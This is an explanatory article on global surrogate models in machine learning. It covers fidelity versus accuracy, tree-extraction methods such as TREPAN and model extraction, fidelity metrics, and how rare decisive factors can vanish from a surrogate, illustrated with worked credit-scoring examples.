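# Global surrogate models and the individual decisions they can leave unexplained

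## What a global surrogate is and what it is used for

A global surrogate is a simple, readable model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complex machine-learning model. It is usually a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a formula with a few terms. The complex model still produces the scores or decisions, and people study the surrogate to learn how the complex model behaves over the whole range of cases it handles.

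### Why some models cannot be read directly

A trained model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a score or a class. These facts are the model's factors, which engineers call "features". For a loan applicant, the factors might be income, existing debt, missed payments and years at the current address, and the output might be a probability of default or a decision to "accept" or "refuse". Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit past records well.

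A person can read some of these functions. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the applicant missed a payment last year, and each route through the questions ends in an answer. Anyone who wants to know why the tree refused an applicant can follow the route. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, often hundreds. With 500 trees the function is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{b=1}^{500}T_b(x)$$

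where $x$ stands for the applicant's factors and $T_b(x)$ for the answer of tree number $b$. Each applicant now follows 500 routes at once. If a route passes through ten questions, the complete account of one score runs to 5,000 answered questions, and usually no single one of them settles the result. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, a comparison of twelve methods for making forests readable, locate the difficulty in exactly this averaging: a single rule may be easy to understand, while the rules of many trees taken together are not.

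Neural networks are hard to read for a related reason. A network passes the factors through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear step, so the effect of one factor depends on the values of the others. The number of weights can be enormous, and publishing them does not make the network understandable. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a count of 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It also cites research that puts the limit of what a person can understand at about seven rules or nodes.

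The term "black-box model" therefore covers both secret models and intricate ones. A random forest can be a black box even to a bank that has full access to it. *Task 3*, a chapter of guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts both random forests and neural networks as black boxes. The guidance has been under review since a new data law arrived in June 2025. The same chapter warns that a very deep decision tree or a very long rule list is also hard to follow, so a surrogate has to be short as well as a simple type of model.

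### Surrogate, local explanation, fidelity and accuracy

A hypothetical bank uses a forest of decision trees to sort borrowers into those likely to repay and those likely to default. An analyst runs the forest on 1,000 past borrowers and fits a small tree to its predictions. The small tree first checks whether the borrower missed a payment in the past year. If so, it predicts default. If not, it predicts default when the borrower's debts exceed 40% of income, and repayment otherwise.

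That small tree is a **global surrogate**. It covers every borrower the forest might assess, and the analyst built it from the forest's outputs without examining the forest's internal structure. A surrogate can also be a small group of trees. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) tests such groups because a single tree may miss patterns within a forest.

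A **local explanation** accounts for one output and is valid for that case or ones close to it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered the loan at £45,000. That may be exactly right for her but wrong for an applicant with the same income and larger debts. Some local explanations also come from surrogates, which the analyst fits only to cases close to the one in question. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Surrogate Models* lists global and local surrogates under one heading, so the word "surrogate" alone doesn't specify the scope. The scope matters because a surrogate for the whole domain can smooth away distinct regimes, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes. If the bank's forest weighs income differently for employees and the self-employed, a two-question tree may well show neither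 pattern.

**Fidelity** is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs match those of the original model. If the small tree and the forest give the same prediction for 940 of the 1,000 borrowers, the tree's fidelity is 94%. Analysts use other measures when the output is a number instead of a class. Comparing outputs is a common evaluation method, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers test explanations. For a local surrogate, the comparison covers only the neighbourhood of the case.

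**Accuracy** compares a model's outputs with the truth. The bank knows which of the 1,000 borrowers repaid. If the forest was right about 870, its accuracy is 87%. The tree disagrees with the forest on 60 borrowers. If the forest was right about 40 of those and the tree about 20, the tree was right about 850 in all, so its accuracy is 85%. If instead the tree had been right about 40 and the forest about 20, the tree would have been more accurate than the forest, with the same fidelity of 94%.

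A surrogate can match its original model closely and still predict poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical values. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases they did worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. This is a defect if the surrogate is used for forecasting, but not necessarily if it is used for explanation, because a surrogate of a bad model should reproduce that model's mistakes. A high fidelity score therefore doesn't show that the original model's outputs are correct.

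### Two meanings of "parameter"

Plain-language accounts often describe a surrogate as a summary built from a model's "most important parameters". This phrase is ambiguous because two technical communities use "parameters" to mean different things.

In engineering, a parameter is commonly an input to the model. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) defines a surrogate as a function from "input parameters" to the quantities an engineer wants to know. In machine learning, a parameter is usually a weight, a number inside the model that is set during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in this sense. A credit model might have 20 parameters in the engineering sense and 100,000 in the machine learning sense.

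The phrase about a summary nearly always refers to the first sense, input factors such as income, debt and missed payments. A customer would learn nothing from a list of the most influential weights. Engineers do sometimes remove weights that contribute little from a trained model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods of this kind for simplifying trained models. The resulting model is smaller but may be as unreadable as before. The two senses nearly coincide only in a plain linear formula, where each factor has its own weight.

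Even in the first sense, the phrase misdescribes how a surrogate is usually built. Analysts normally let the fitting procedure select whichever factors help the simple model reproduce the original model's outputs, rather than first ranking the original model's factors and building a summary from the top of the list. The selected factors may or may not be the ones that most affect the original model's outputs.

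### Three things that share a name

Packt's *Global surrogates*, a textbook chapter, calls "surrogate model" an overloaded term, and much of the confusion comes from engineering. An aircraft designer may have a simulation of airflow that takes hours to run for each wing shape. To try thousands of shapes, the designer fits a fast statistical model to a limited number of simulation runs and searches with that model instead. Engineers call the fast model a surrogate, an emulator or a metamodel. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish such an emulator from the simplified proxy used in explainable machine learning. An emulator is built for speed and doesn't need to be interpretable. Palar and colleagues complain that emulators often make a simulation more opaque, and they survey explanation methods that engineers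 can apply to the emulator itself.

The meaning of "fidelity" changes with the meaning of "surrogate". *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* states that a surrogate always has less fidelity than the model that generated it, where fidelity means closeness to the physical system. That is nearer to what machine learning calls accuracy. If fidelity meant agreement with the original model, as it does in machine learning, the axiom would be trivial, because any model agrees perfectly with itself.

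People also mistake a simple model trained directly on real outcomes for a surrogate. It can look identical to one, with the same two questions in the same tree, but it was trained on what borrowers did, not on what the forest predicted about them. Mairhöfer and colleagues separate the two in their comparison, using a decision tree fitted to observed outcomes only as a reference point. The separation is necessary because, as Vidal and Ferry stress, several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different factors. A tree that predicts default about as well as the forest is therefore no evidence of how the forest makes its predictions.

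*Surrogate Models*, a newsletter article from the Society of Actuaries, compares three models using records of French motor liability policies. The first is a generalised linear model, the additive kind of formula that insurers traditionally use for pricing. The second is an XGBoost model, a black box that combines many decision trees. The third, and the only surrogate, is a generalised linear model fitted to the XGBoost model's predictions. The XGBoost model had a smaller average error than the traditional formula on one measure and about the same error on another, and the surrogate's errors were nearly identical to the XGBoost model's. The article concludes that a surrogate could combine predictive power with explainability. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because two models can have the same average error and still produce different prices for the same driver. The comparison therefore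 does not by itself establish high fidelity, and the article warns that a surrogate may track the original well for one group of customers and badly for another.

The article also considers letting the surrogate set prices, partly because insurers' software can already handle formulas of that type. The surrogate would then be the model used to make the decision, and reading its formula would explain the price directly. The ICO describes a more cautious arrangement in banking and insurance, where some firms use a readable model for decisions about customers and run an opaque "challenger" beside it for comparison and for ideas about which factors to use. There too, the reasons given to a customer come from the model used to make the decision, so no surrogate is needed.

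### Who uses surrogates, and for what

Developers use global surrogates to look for faults in a model. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a table of explanation methods, recommends them for diagnosing and improving a model and for exposing bias or overfitting, where a model learns accidents of the training data as if they were rules. If a surrogate for a hospital's risk model split patients first by the ward that entered the record, the developers would have good reason to investigate. They want to know what the model does in general and whether any of it looks wrong. A rough surrogate can be enough for this, since they can test whatever it suggests on the original model.

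Banks and insurers have to describe their models to other people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the rules that financial authorities in five countries set for managing model risk. They found that the documentation must cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and that validators independent of the developers must check its soundness. A firm can use a short surrogate as a readable description of the model's logic. Insurers are also forbidden to use certain factors, such as race, and the SOA article suggests that a regulator might more readily approve a model that comes with a surrogate. The article leaves for further research whether a surrogate can "hide" factors that the original model uses, which is an important question for a regulator. Validators and regulators ask whether the model is fit for its purpose and whether it obeys the rules across the whole book of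 business.

An outside auditor may only be able to submit cases to a model and record the results. Those inputs and outputs are enough to fit a surrogate, which can help the auditor learn what the system does without relying on its owner's claims. In this setting, "surrogate" can also refer to a complex model. The Packt chapter mentions using one black-box model to approximate another that is inaccessible, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models, whose internals researchers can inspect, as proxies for closed commercial ones.

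A person affected by a decision has a narrower question. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and perhaps what she could change, and in some places the law entitles her to reasons. She cares about how the model treats applicants in general mainly where that helps explain her own case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that explanations of a model's overall functioning concern developers, validators and regulators, while individual customers need to know which inputs drove their own result. The ICO asks organisations for both kinds but gives priority to explanations of individual decisions, reasoning that explanations are primarily for the people affected.

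Mairhöfer and colleagues give the usual justification for surrogates, which is that people can read a surrogate in place of the black-box model, both for the general pattern and for individual predictions, if it matches the model closely enough. The ICO cautions that surrogates are imperfect approximations and that relying on them too heavily may be misleading. In the invented bank, the small tree disagrees with the forest on 60 borrowers, so it cannot be used to explain the forest's predictions for them. For the other 940, the predictions match, but the reason found in the tree, a missed payment or a high debt, may or may not have affected the forest's prediction.

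## How a surrogate is built and checked

To build a surrogate of the bank's forest, an analyst needs borrowers' records and permission to run the forest on them. The analyst chooses the inputs, records the forest's output for each one, and fits a simple model of limited size to those outputs. The analyst then tests how often the model agrees with the forest on new inputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues call this "oracle coaching", with the forest as the oracle.

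### Fitting a small tree

Suppose that the forest predicts default for 200 of the 1,000 borrowers in the earlier example. The analyst writes the forest's prediction beside each record. A standard tree-building method such as CART (short for "classification and regression trees") then searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the 200 predicted defaulters from the 800 predicted repayers. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity,

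$$H=1-\sum_y p_y^2$$

where $p_y$ is the share of a group for which the forest gives prediction $y$. The impurity is zero when the whole group has the same prediction. For the 1,000 borrowers it is $1-(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.32$.

Now suppose that 150 borrowers missed a payment and that the forest predicts default for 135 of them. The other 850 include the remaining 65 predicted defaulters. The two groups have impurities of 0.18 and about 0.14, which average about 0.15 when weighted by group size. CART makes this calculation for every factor and every possible cut-off and keeps the question with the lowest average. It then repeats the search inside each group.

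Among the 850, the best question might be whether debts exceed 40% of income. The forest predicts default for 30 of the 40 borrowers above that line and 35 of the 810 below it. The finished tree has two questions and three end points, called leaves. Its predictions differ from the forest's for 15 borrowers in the first leaf, 10 in the second and 35 in the third. These are the 60 disagreements in the earlier example.

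Mairhöfer and colleagues note that CART's search can favour factors with many possible cut-offs. Income has hundreds and "missed a payment" has only one, so income has more chances to look useful by luck. An alternative method, CTree, first chooses the factor by statistical tests and then looks for the cut-off.

More questions would bring the tree closer to the forest but make it harder to read. The analyst is therefore trying to solve

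$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_i),g(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $\mathcal{G}$ such as decision trees, and $L$ measures their disagreement on case $x_i$. The term $\Omega(g)$ measures the surrogate's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of complexity. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* gives the design goal in the same two-part form and lists tree depth, the number of rules and the number of active terms as possible measures of complexity.

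Which surrogate is better depends on the penalty per leaf. Suppose that the three-leaf tree disagrees with the forest on 6% of cases and a twelve-leaf tree on 3%. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the totals are 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 for the smaller tree and 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15 for the larger one, so the smaller tree is better because its total is lower. With a penalty of 0.001, the totals are 0.063 and 0.042, and the larger tree is better. The analyst sets the penalty according to how much they expect people to read, and it can't be derived from the data. Many methods use a fixed limit on size instead of a penalty.

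### TREPAN

As a CART tree grows, each new question is based on fewer records. In the example, only 40 borrowers reach the high-debt branch, so any further question there would rest on those 40 records. A surrogate can avoid this shortage because the original model can label as many new inputs as the analyst generates. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), an early and influential method that uses this idea to turn neural networks into decision trees.

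TREPAN first runs the network on the network's training examples and records the answers as labels. It requires at least 1,000 labelled cases at any point in the tree before it chooses a question there. If only 40 real records reach the high-debt branch, TREPAN generates 960 artificial ones and runs the network on each. Every generated case has to meet the conditions that lead to the branch, here no missed payment and debts above 40% of income. TREPAN draws the remaining factors at random from the values each one takes in the training data.

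The order of growth also differs from CART's. At each stage TREPAN expands the node, or point in the tree, with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}\times(1-\text{fidelity})$$

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. Multiplying reach by one minus fidelity gives the share of all cases on which the tree still disagrees at that node. After the first question in the bank example, the missed-payment node has a reach of 0.15 and a fidelity of 0.90, so it scores 0.015. The other node has a reach of 0.85 and a fidelity of about 0.92, so it scores 0.065. TREPAN would expand the second node, although the tree agrees with the forest slightly more often there. Under a tight limit on size, a node for a rare group may therefore never be expanded. A node that only 0.5% of applicants reach scores 0.0025 even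 if the tree is wrong about half of them.

Each question in a TREPAN tree can combine several conditions in what Craven and Shavlik call an m-of-n test. An applicant might go to the "default" side if at least two of three conditions hold: a missed payment, debts above 40% of income, and less than a year at the current address. An ordinary tree needs five questions to express this rule. To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others one at a time, either keeping the required number the same or raising it by one.

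The tree stops growing at a node when the sampled cases show, with high probability, that the network assigns nearly all cases there to the same class. In the experiments, the whole tree also stopped growing once it had 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree four questions deep.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four data sets and measured fidelity on real examples held back from training. The table compares the networks with TREPAN's trees and with trees that C4.5, a standard method of the time, built directly from the true outcomes.

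| Data set | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Craven and Shavlik describe the trees as close approximations to the networks, which is generous for the promoter data, where the tree and the network disagreed on one test case in seven. The networks were also tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so these results provide little evidence of how well a short tree would match a large modern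 network.

TREPAN's trees had between 9 and 12 internal nodes on average, compared with 155 for C4.5 on the protein-coding data. The node count understates their complexity because each m-of-n test combines several conditions in one node. TREPAN's ten nodes for protein coding contained 36 conditions.

### Where the artificial inputs come from

In the thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) discusses two ways of choosing inputs. The analyst can spread them evenly over every possible combination of values, which suits someone who wants the surrogate to be equally faithful everywhere, or imitate the population that the model actually meets. Craven chose the second way because there may be no concise tree that describes the network well everywhere, so the tree should be most faithful where examples are most likely to occur. As a result, the tree can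 be less faithful on unusual cases.

A surrogate can also be fitted on real records whose outcomes are unknown, since it needs only the forest's output for each record. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so their records are of little use for training the forest, but the bank can still use them to fit a surrogate.

Craven acknowledges that TREPAN models each factor separately when it invents records, ignoring the links between them. If some applicants are 19 and others have spent 30 years with the same employer, it can give both values to one invented applicant. The forest will return a prediction for this impossible person, since it can process any combination of numbers, but no real record constrained that prediction. The tree may then use one of its few splits to reproduce predictions for people who cannot exist.

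Craven's partial remedy is to estimate the distributions again inside the tree. At a node that only applicants under 25 reach, TREPAN estimates job tenure from those applicants alone, so the distribution no longer includes 30-year careers. Because the new estimate uses fewer records, TREPAN adopts it only if a statistical test finds that the distribution at the node differs significantly from the one higher up. The method still does not account for links between factors that the tree has not yet split on.

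### Model extraction and its limit

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, replaced separate distributions with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training records as a set of overlapping clouds, each with its own typical value and spread for every factor. One cloud might hold young tenants with short careers and another older homeowners with long ones. A person drawn from the first cloud is unlikely to have 30 years of employment. Factors still vary independently within a cloud, so implausible people still appear, but less often.

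The method can also draw directly from any branch of the tree. Suppose that the branch requires each factor $x_i$ to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The method first gives each cloud $j$ a new weight,

$$\tilde{\phi}_j\;\propto\;\phi_j\prod_i P_j(s_i\le x_i\le t_i)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the cloud's share of the population and $P_j(s_i\le x_i\le t_i)$ is the probability that a member of the cloud has a value of factor $i$ within the branch's limits. The method calculates this probability from a bell curve with the cloud's own mean and spread. The product is the probability that a member of the cloud meets the branch's conditions. If young tenants make up 70% of the population and 5% of them have high debts, while homeowners make up 30% and 20% of them do, the new weights are in the ratio 0.035 to 0.06. About 63% of the draws for the high-debt branch should then come from the homeowners. The method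 picks a cloud in these proportions and draws each factor from a bell curve that it cuts off at the branch's limits, so every draw lands in the branch.

An older method, the "born-again" tree method that Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, draws cases from the whole population and discards those that fail a branch's conditions. If 4% of applicants belong in a branch, 2,000 draws leave about 80 usable cases, and each further condition reduces that number. Bastani and colleagues found that, for this reason, the method could not generate many new points deep in the tree.

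They also proved a convergence theorem. Let $T^*$ be the "exact greedy tree", the tree of a given size that the procedure would build if it knew the true share of each prediction in every branch instead of estimating it from samples. Let $\hat{T}$ be the tree that it builds from $n$ samples per branch. Under mild conditions, including that no two candidate questions tie exactly, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an $n$ large enough that

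$$\Pr_x\big[\hat{T}(x)=T^*(x)\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples.

The original model does not appear in this inequality, so the theorem guarantees only that sampling error in the tree shrinks as samples accumulate, not that the exact greedy tree resembles the forest. A tree with 16 leaves cannot reproduce a forest that gives a hundred groups of applicants a hundred different scores, however many samples the analyst draws. The greedy search is another obstacle because it picks each question without looking ahead. If the forest predicts default when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition separates the predictions well on its own, and the search may skip both.

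The extra sampling raised fidelity by varying amounts. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees fitted to the same models' outputs in twelve further tests, and their trees had higher fidelity every time. The fidelity score rose from 0.818 to 0.900 for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, but only from 0.967 to 0.970 for one trained on skin disease data.

### Fitting the same model twice

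A surrogate that changes whenever the analyst repeats the fit is a poor guide to the original model. Bastani and colleagues checked for this with a model that predicts diabetes risk from diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic data. They extracted ten trees with their own method and ten with the born-again method, then compared the trees in pairs and counted how many nodes in the same position had the same factor and cut-off.

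With 2,000 samples, 52% of nodes matched under their method and 22% under the born-again method. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to 67% and 25%, so a third of the nodes under their method still differed from one run to the next. The measure is strict, since a small shift in a cut-off counts as a complete mismatch. Even so, two analysts who follow the same procedure on the same task could give a regulator trees with noticeably different questions.

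Fitting a surrogate repeatedly can show which findings deserve trust. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included an input it should not have had, the time until the cancer returned. Across ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets, this input appeared in every extracted tree but was the first question in only six. An analyst could safely conclude that the forests relied on it, but whether it appeared to come first would depend on which tree the analyst saw.

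### Linear and additive surrogates

A surrogate can also be a formula. The simplest is linear,

$$g(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p$$

and the analyst chooses the coefficients $\beta$ to minimise the squared differences from the original model's scores. To keep the formula short, the analyst can start with the constant $\beta_0$ alone and add, one at a time, the factor that most improves the fit, until further factors no longer help. The motor-insurance surrogate in the SOA article was a close relative of this type. A plain linear formula assumes that each extra £1,000 of income changes the score by the same amount for everyone, at every level of income.

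An additive surrogate relaxes part of that assumption by replacing each product $\beta_jx_j$ with a curve $s_j(x_j)$, so the score can rise steeply between £15,000 and £25,000 of income and hardly at all above £60,000. A reader can inspect one curve per factor. The curves are still added together, so the effect of income cannot depend on employment status unless the analyst includes a term for that combination. Other methods divide the population with a short tree and fit a separate formula in each part.

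Like trees, formulas vary between fits. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes summarising a black-box model in a table of linear coefficients and includes a check for this variation. The analyst draws many random samples, with replacement, from the cases used for the fit, refits the formula to each sample and compares the coefficients. If the coefficient for income is positive in half of the refits and negative in the other half, a reader should draw no conclusion from its sign, even if the formula as a whole tracks the original model well.

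### Putting a number on agreement

For a model that outputs classes, such as the bank's forest, the formula for fidelity on $m$ test cases is

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity should be compared with a baseline, such as a rule that ignores the application and always answers "repayment". The bank's forest predicts repayment for 800 of the 1,000 borrowers, so this rule has a fidelity of 80%, and the small tree's 94% is 14 points higher. If the forest predicted default for only 3% of borrowers, the rule would score 97%, higher than many surrogates that do use the application. For models with two classes, Bastani and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's "high risk" answers that match the model's with the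 share of the model's "high risk" answers that the surrogate reproduces. A rule that never answers "high risk" has an F1 score of zero.

For a model that outputs scores, the usual measure is R-squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i)-\bar{f}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the original model's scores. The numerator adds up the squared residuals, and the denominator measures how much the original scores vary. Suppose that the forest gives five applicants default probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4. A tree with a single question gives the first three 0.2 and the last two 0.7. The squared residuals add up to 0.04 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.34, so R-squared is $1-0.04/0.34$, or about 0.88. A surrogate that gives everyone the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.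 R-squared therefore has a baseline built in, which the share of equal classes lacks.

Neither number measures whether people draw correct conclusions from the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about the diabetes model using either a tree with 31 nodes or a shorter rule list. On one question about which conditions mattered for a group of patients, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list, so a smaller surrogate was not necessarily easier to use. The researchers then checked four of the questions against the forest itself by running it on suitable samples. The correct reading of the tree matched the forest's results on all four questions, and the correct reading of the rule list matched on three.

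### Why the figure depends on the test inputs

The 94% in the bank example is likely to be too high because it was measured on the same 1,000 borrowers used to fit the tree, and a fitting procedure can pick up chance patterns in its sample. *SAILS* (2026), which fits additive surrogates to the effects of single factors, reports R-squared values of at least 0.999 on the cases used for the fit and warns that such scores cannot reveal overfitting. To check for overfitting, the analyst has to run both models on records that were not used for the fit.

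Testing a surrogate on unseen records can overstate its accuracy if those records closely resemble the training data. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) uses a forest as a fast stand-in for a simulator of human physiology, which makes it a surrogate in the engineering sense. Depending on the output, the forest's R-squared was between 0.993 and 0.99997 on the training runs and between 0.949 and 0.9998 in a standard test on left-out runs. But the runs came in sequences in which neighbours differed in only one of seven inputs, so almost every left-out run had a near-duplicate in the training data. According to the paper, only a third test, which withheld whole sequences, was a fair one, and in that test the forest generalised better for some outputs than for others. A bank has the same problem if customers apply several times with nearly identical details, so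 all of one customer's applications should go into either the fitting set or the test set.

Fidelity also depends on the mix of people in the test. Suppose that the small tree agrees with the forest on 97% of 900 employees and 67% of 100 self-employed borrowers. Overall fidelity is then 94% (873 + 67 = 940 of 1,000). If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, it falls to 82%, although neither model has changed. A fidelity figure therefore applies to a particular pair of models on a particular population. If the test inputs are artificial, so is that population, and it can include impossible people, such as 19-year-olds with 30-year careers. Craven and Shavlik, like Bastani and colleagues, avoided this problem by using artificial inputs for fitting and real, held-out records for testing.

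### How much fidelity is enough

There is no agreed threshold for how closely a surrogate must match the original model. The ICO guidance recommends R-squared as a good measure of this but sets no minimum value. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the weaknesses of explanation techniques, and note that only a few national financial authorities have issued specific guidance on managing model risk, most of it written without modern AI in mind. They also report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises insurers to consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, which also leaves the judgement to the firm.

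Recent research papers are no more definite about how much fidelity is enough. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* recommends its compact surrogates when their fidelity and accuracy "meet application requirements". *φ-Table* advises reading the coefficients more narrowly when fidelity is low, but sets no level below which the table is unusable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* says analysts should supplement a single score with the share of test cases on which the fit is acceptable, and mark the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

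A universal fidelity threshold would be hard to justify, because the harm from a disagreement depends on how people use the surrogate. A developer looking for suspicious factors may learn something useful from a tree that matches the forest on 85% of cases, because the developer will then test the suspicion on the forest itself. If a bank makes 200,000 decisions a year and explains them with a surrogate that has 99% fidelity, it would give 2,000 applicants an explanation of a result that the forest did not produce. A high R-squared does not rule out large individual errors either. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) contains a proof that R-squared can be as close to 1 as anyone likes while the surrogate misses one case by more than the full range of the original model's scores.

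## Which factors drop out, and why a high fidelity score can hide it

A surrogate short enough to read can include only some of the original model's factors. The fitting procedure keeps those that most improve the match across all the cases in its sample. It therefore often drops a factor that decides a few cases outright in favor of factors that shift every case a little.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a model whose formula is known. An invented lender scores its applicants by

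$$\text{score}=600+100\,I-80\,D-200\,F$$

where $I$ is 1 for an applicant with a high income, $D$ is 1 for high debt and $F$ is 1 for a fraud flag, and each is 0 otherwise. The lender approves scores of 580 or more. Half of the applicants have a high income, half have high debt and 1% have a fraud flag. The three factors are independent, so knowing one of them reveals nothing about the others. A flag always leads to refusal, because it takes even the best possible score from 700 down to 500. Nobody would need a surrogate for a formula this short, but if it stands in for a black-box model, every error of the surrogate becomes easy to count.

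### Importance as an average

Global explanation methods describe how a model behaves on average for a given data set, as the overview *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) explains. One common measure of a factor's importance begins with individual cases. For case $j$, it gives factor $i$ a contribution $\phi_i^{(j)}$, the amount by which the factor moves that case's output away from the average output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) ranks factors by the total size of these contributions over all $N$ cases. Dividing by $N$ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives an average:

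$$\text{importance}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\phi_i^{(j)}\big|$$

In the lender's formula, a factor's contribution is the points it gives an applicant minus the points it gives on average. Its importance is the average size of that contribution, ignoring sign. High income adds 100 points to half of the applicants, so it contributes +50 for them and −50 for the rest, and its importance is 50. The same calculation gives debt an importance of 40. The fraud flag subtracts 2 points on average, so it contributes −198 for a flagged applicant and +2 for everyone else. Its importance is 0.01 × 198 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.96.

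The flag ranks last by a factor of ten, although it moves a flagged applicant's score about four times as far as income does. A trivial factor that moved half of the applicants' scores by 8 points would rank just above it. Permutation importance, another popular measure, produces a similar ranking. It is how much worse the model performs when one factor's values are shuffled among the cases. If the lender measures this by the share of decisions that change, shuffling income changes about 25% of decisions and shuffling the flag changes about 1.5%.

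*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the problem as a single number that conflates the size of an effect with how common it is. For a model that predicts mortality, the paper replaces the usual bar chart of average importance with a plot that has one dot per person for each factor. Many medical test values have long tails in this plot, with most people's dots near zero and a few far out, so a factor with low global importance can be extremely important for specific individuals. The rare effects in the mortality model all raise the predicted risk, which the paper attributes to there being many ways to die abnormally early and few to live abnormally long. If credit and insurance scores follow the same pattern, most people whose decisive factor is missing from a surrogate will have bad scores.

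A rare factor can also disappear before anyone trains the original model. Developers often discard inputs that apply to very few people, because so few cases can't support a reliable estimate of the input's effect. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) describe a threshold rule in which the model includes a characteristic only if at least a certain share of people report it. With a threshold of 2%, the lender's fraud flag would not enter the scoring formula. They argue that the losses accumulate in minority groups, whose relevant characteristics are the most likely to fall below any threshold, and they propose that institutions publish how well the chosen inputs cover the people concerned. They have tried the proposal only on synthetic data. A fidelity score can't reveal this loss, because a surrogate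 that perfectly matches a model without the factor will lack the factor too.

### Dividing the variance among the factors

To see what a missing factor costs in R-squared, an analyst can divide the variation in the original model's scores among the factors. The method is called functional ANOVA, after "analysis of variance", and it writes the model as a sum of terms:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

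Here $f_0$ is the average output. The single-factor term $f_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i]-f_0$ is the amount by which the average output changes once the value of factor $i$ is known. The pair term $f_{ij}$ is what the two factors do together beyond the sum of their separate effects, and terms for three or more factors follow the same pattern. If the factors are independent, the terms are uncorrelated with one another and their variances add up to the variance of the output:

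$$\text{Var}(f)=\sum_i\text{Var}(f_i)+\sum_{i<j}\text{Var}(f_{ij})+\dots$$

Each term's share of the total variance is called its Sobol' index. These indices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The lender's formula has no interactions, so it has only three terms. A yes-or-no factor worth $a$ points that applies to a share $p$ of cases has variance $a^2p(1-p)$.

| Factor | Points | Applicants affected | Average contribution | Variance | Share of variance |
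|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +100 | 50% | 50 | 2,500 | 55.6% |
| High debt | −80 | 50% | 40 | 1,600 | 35.6% |
| Fraud flag | −200 | 1% | 3.96 | 396 | 8.8% |

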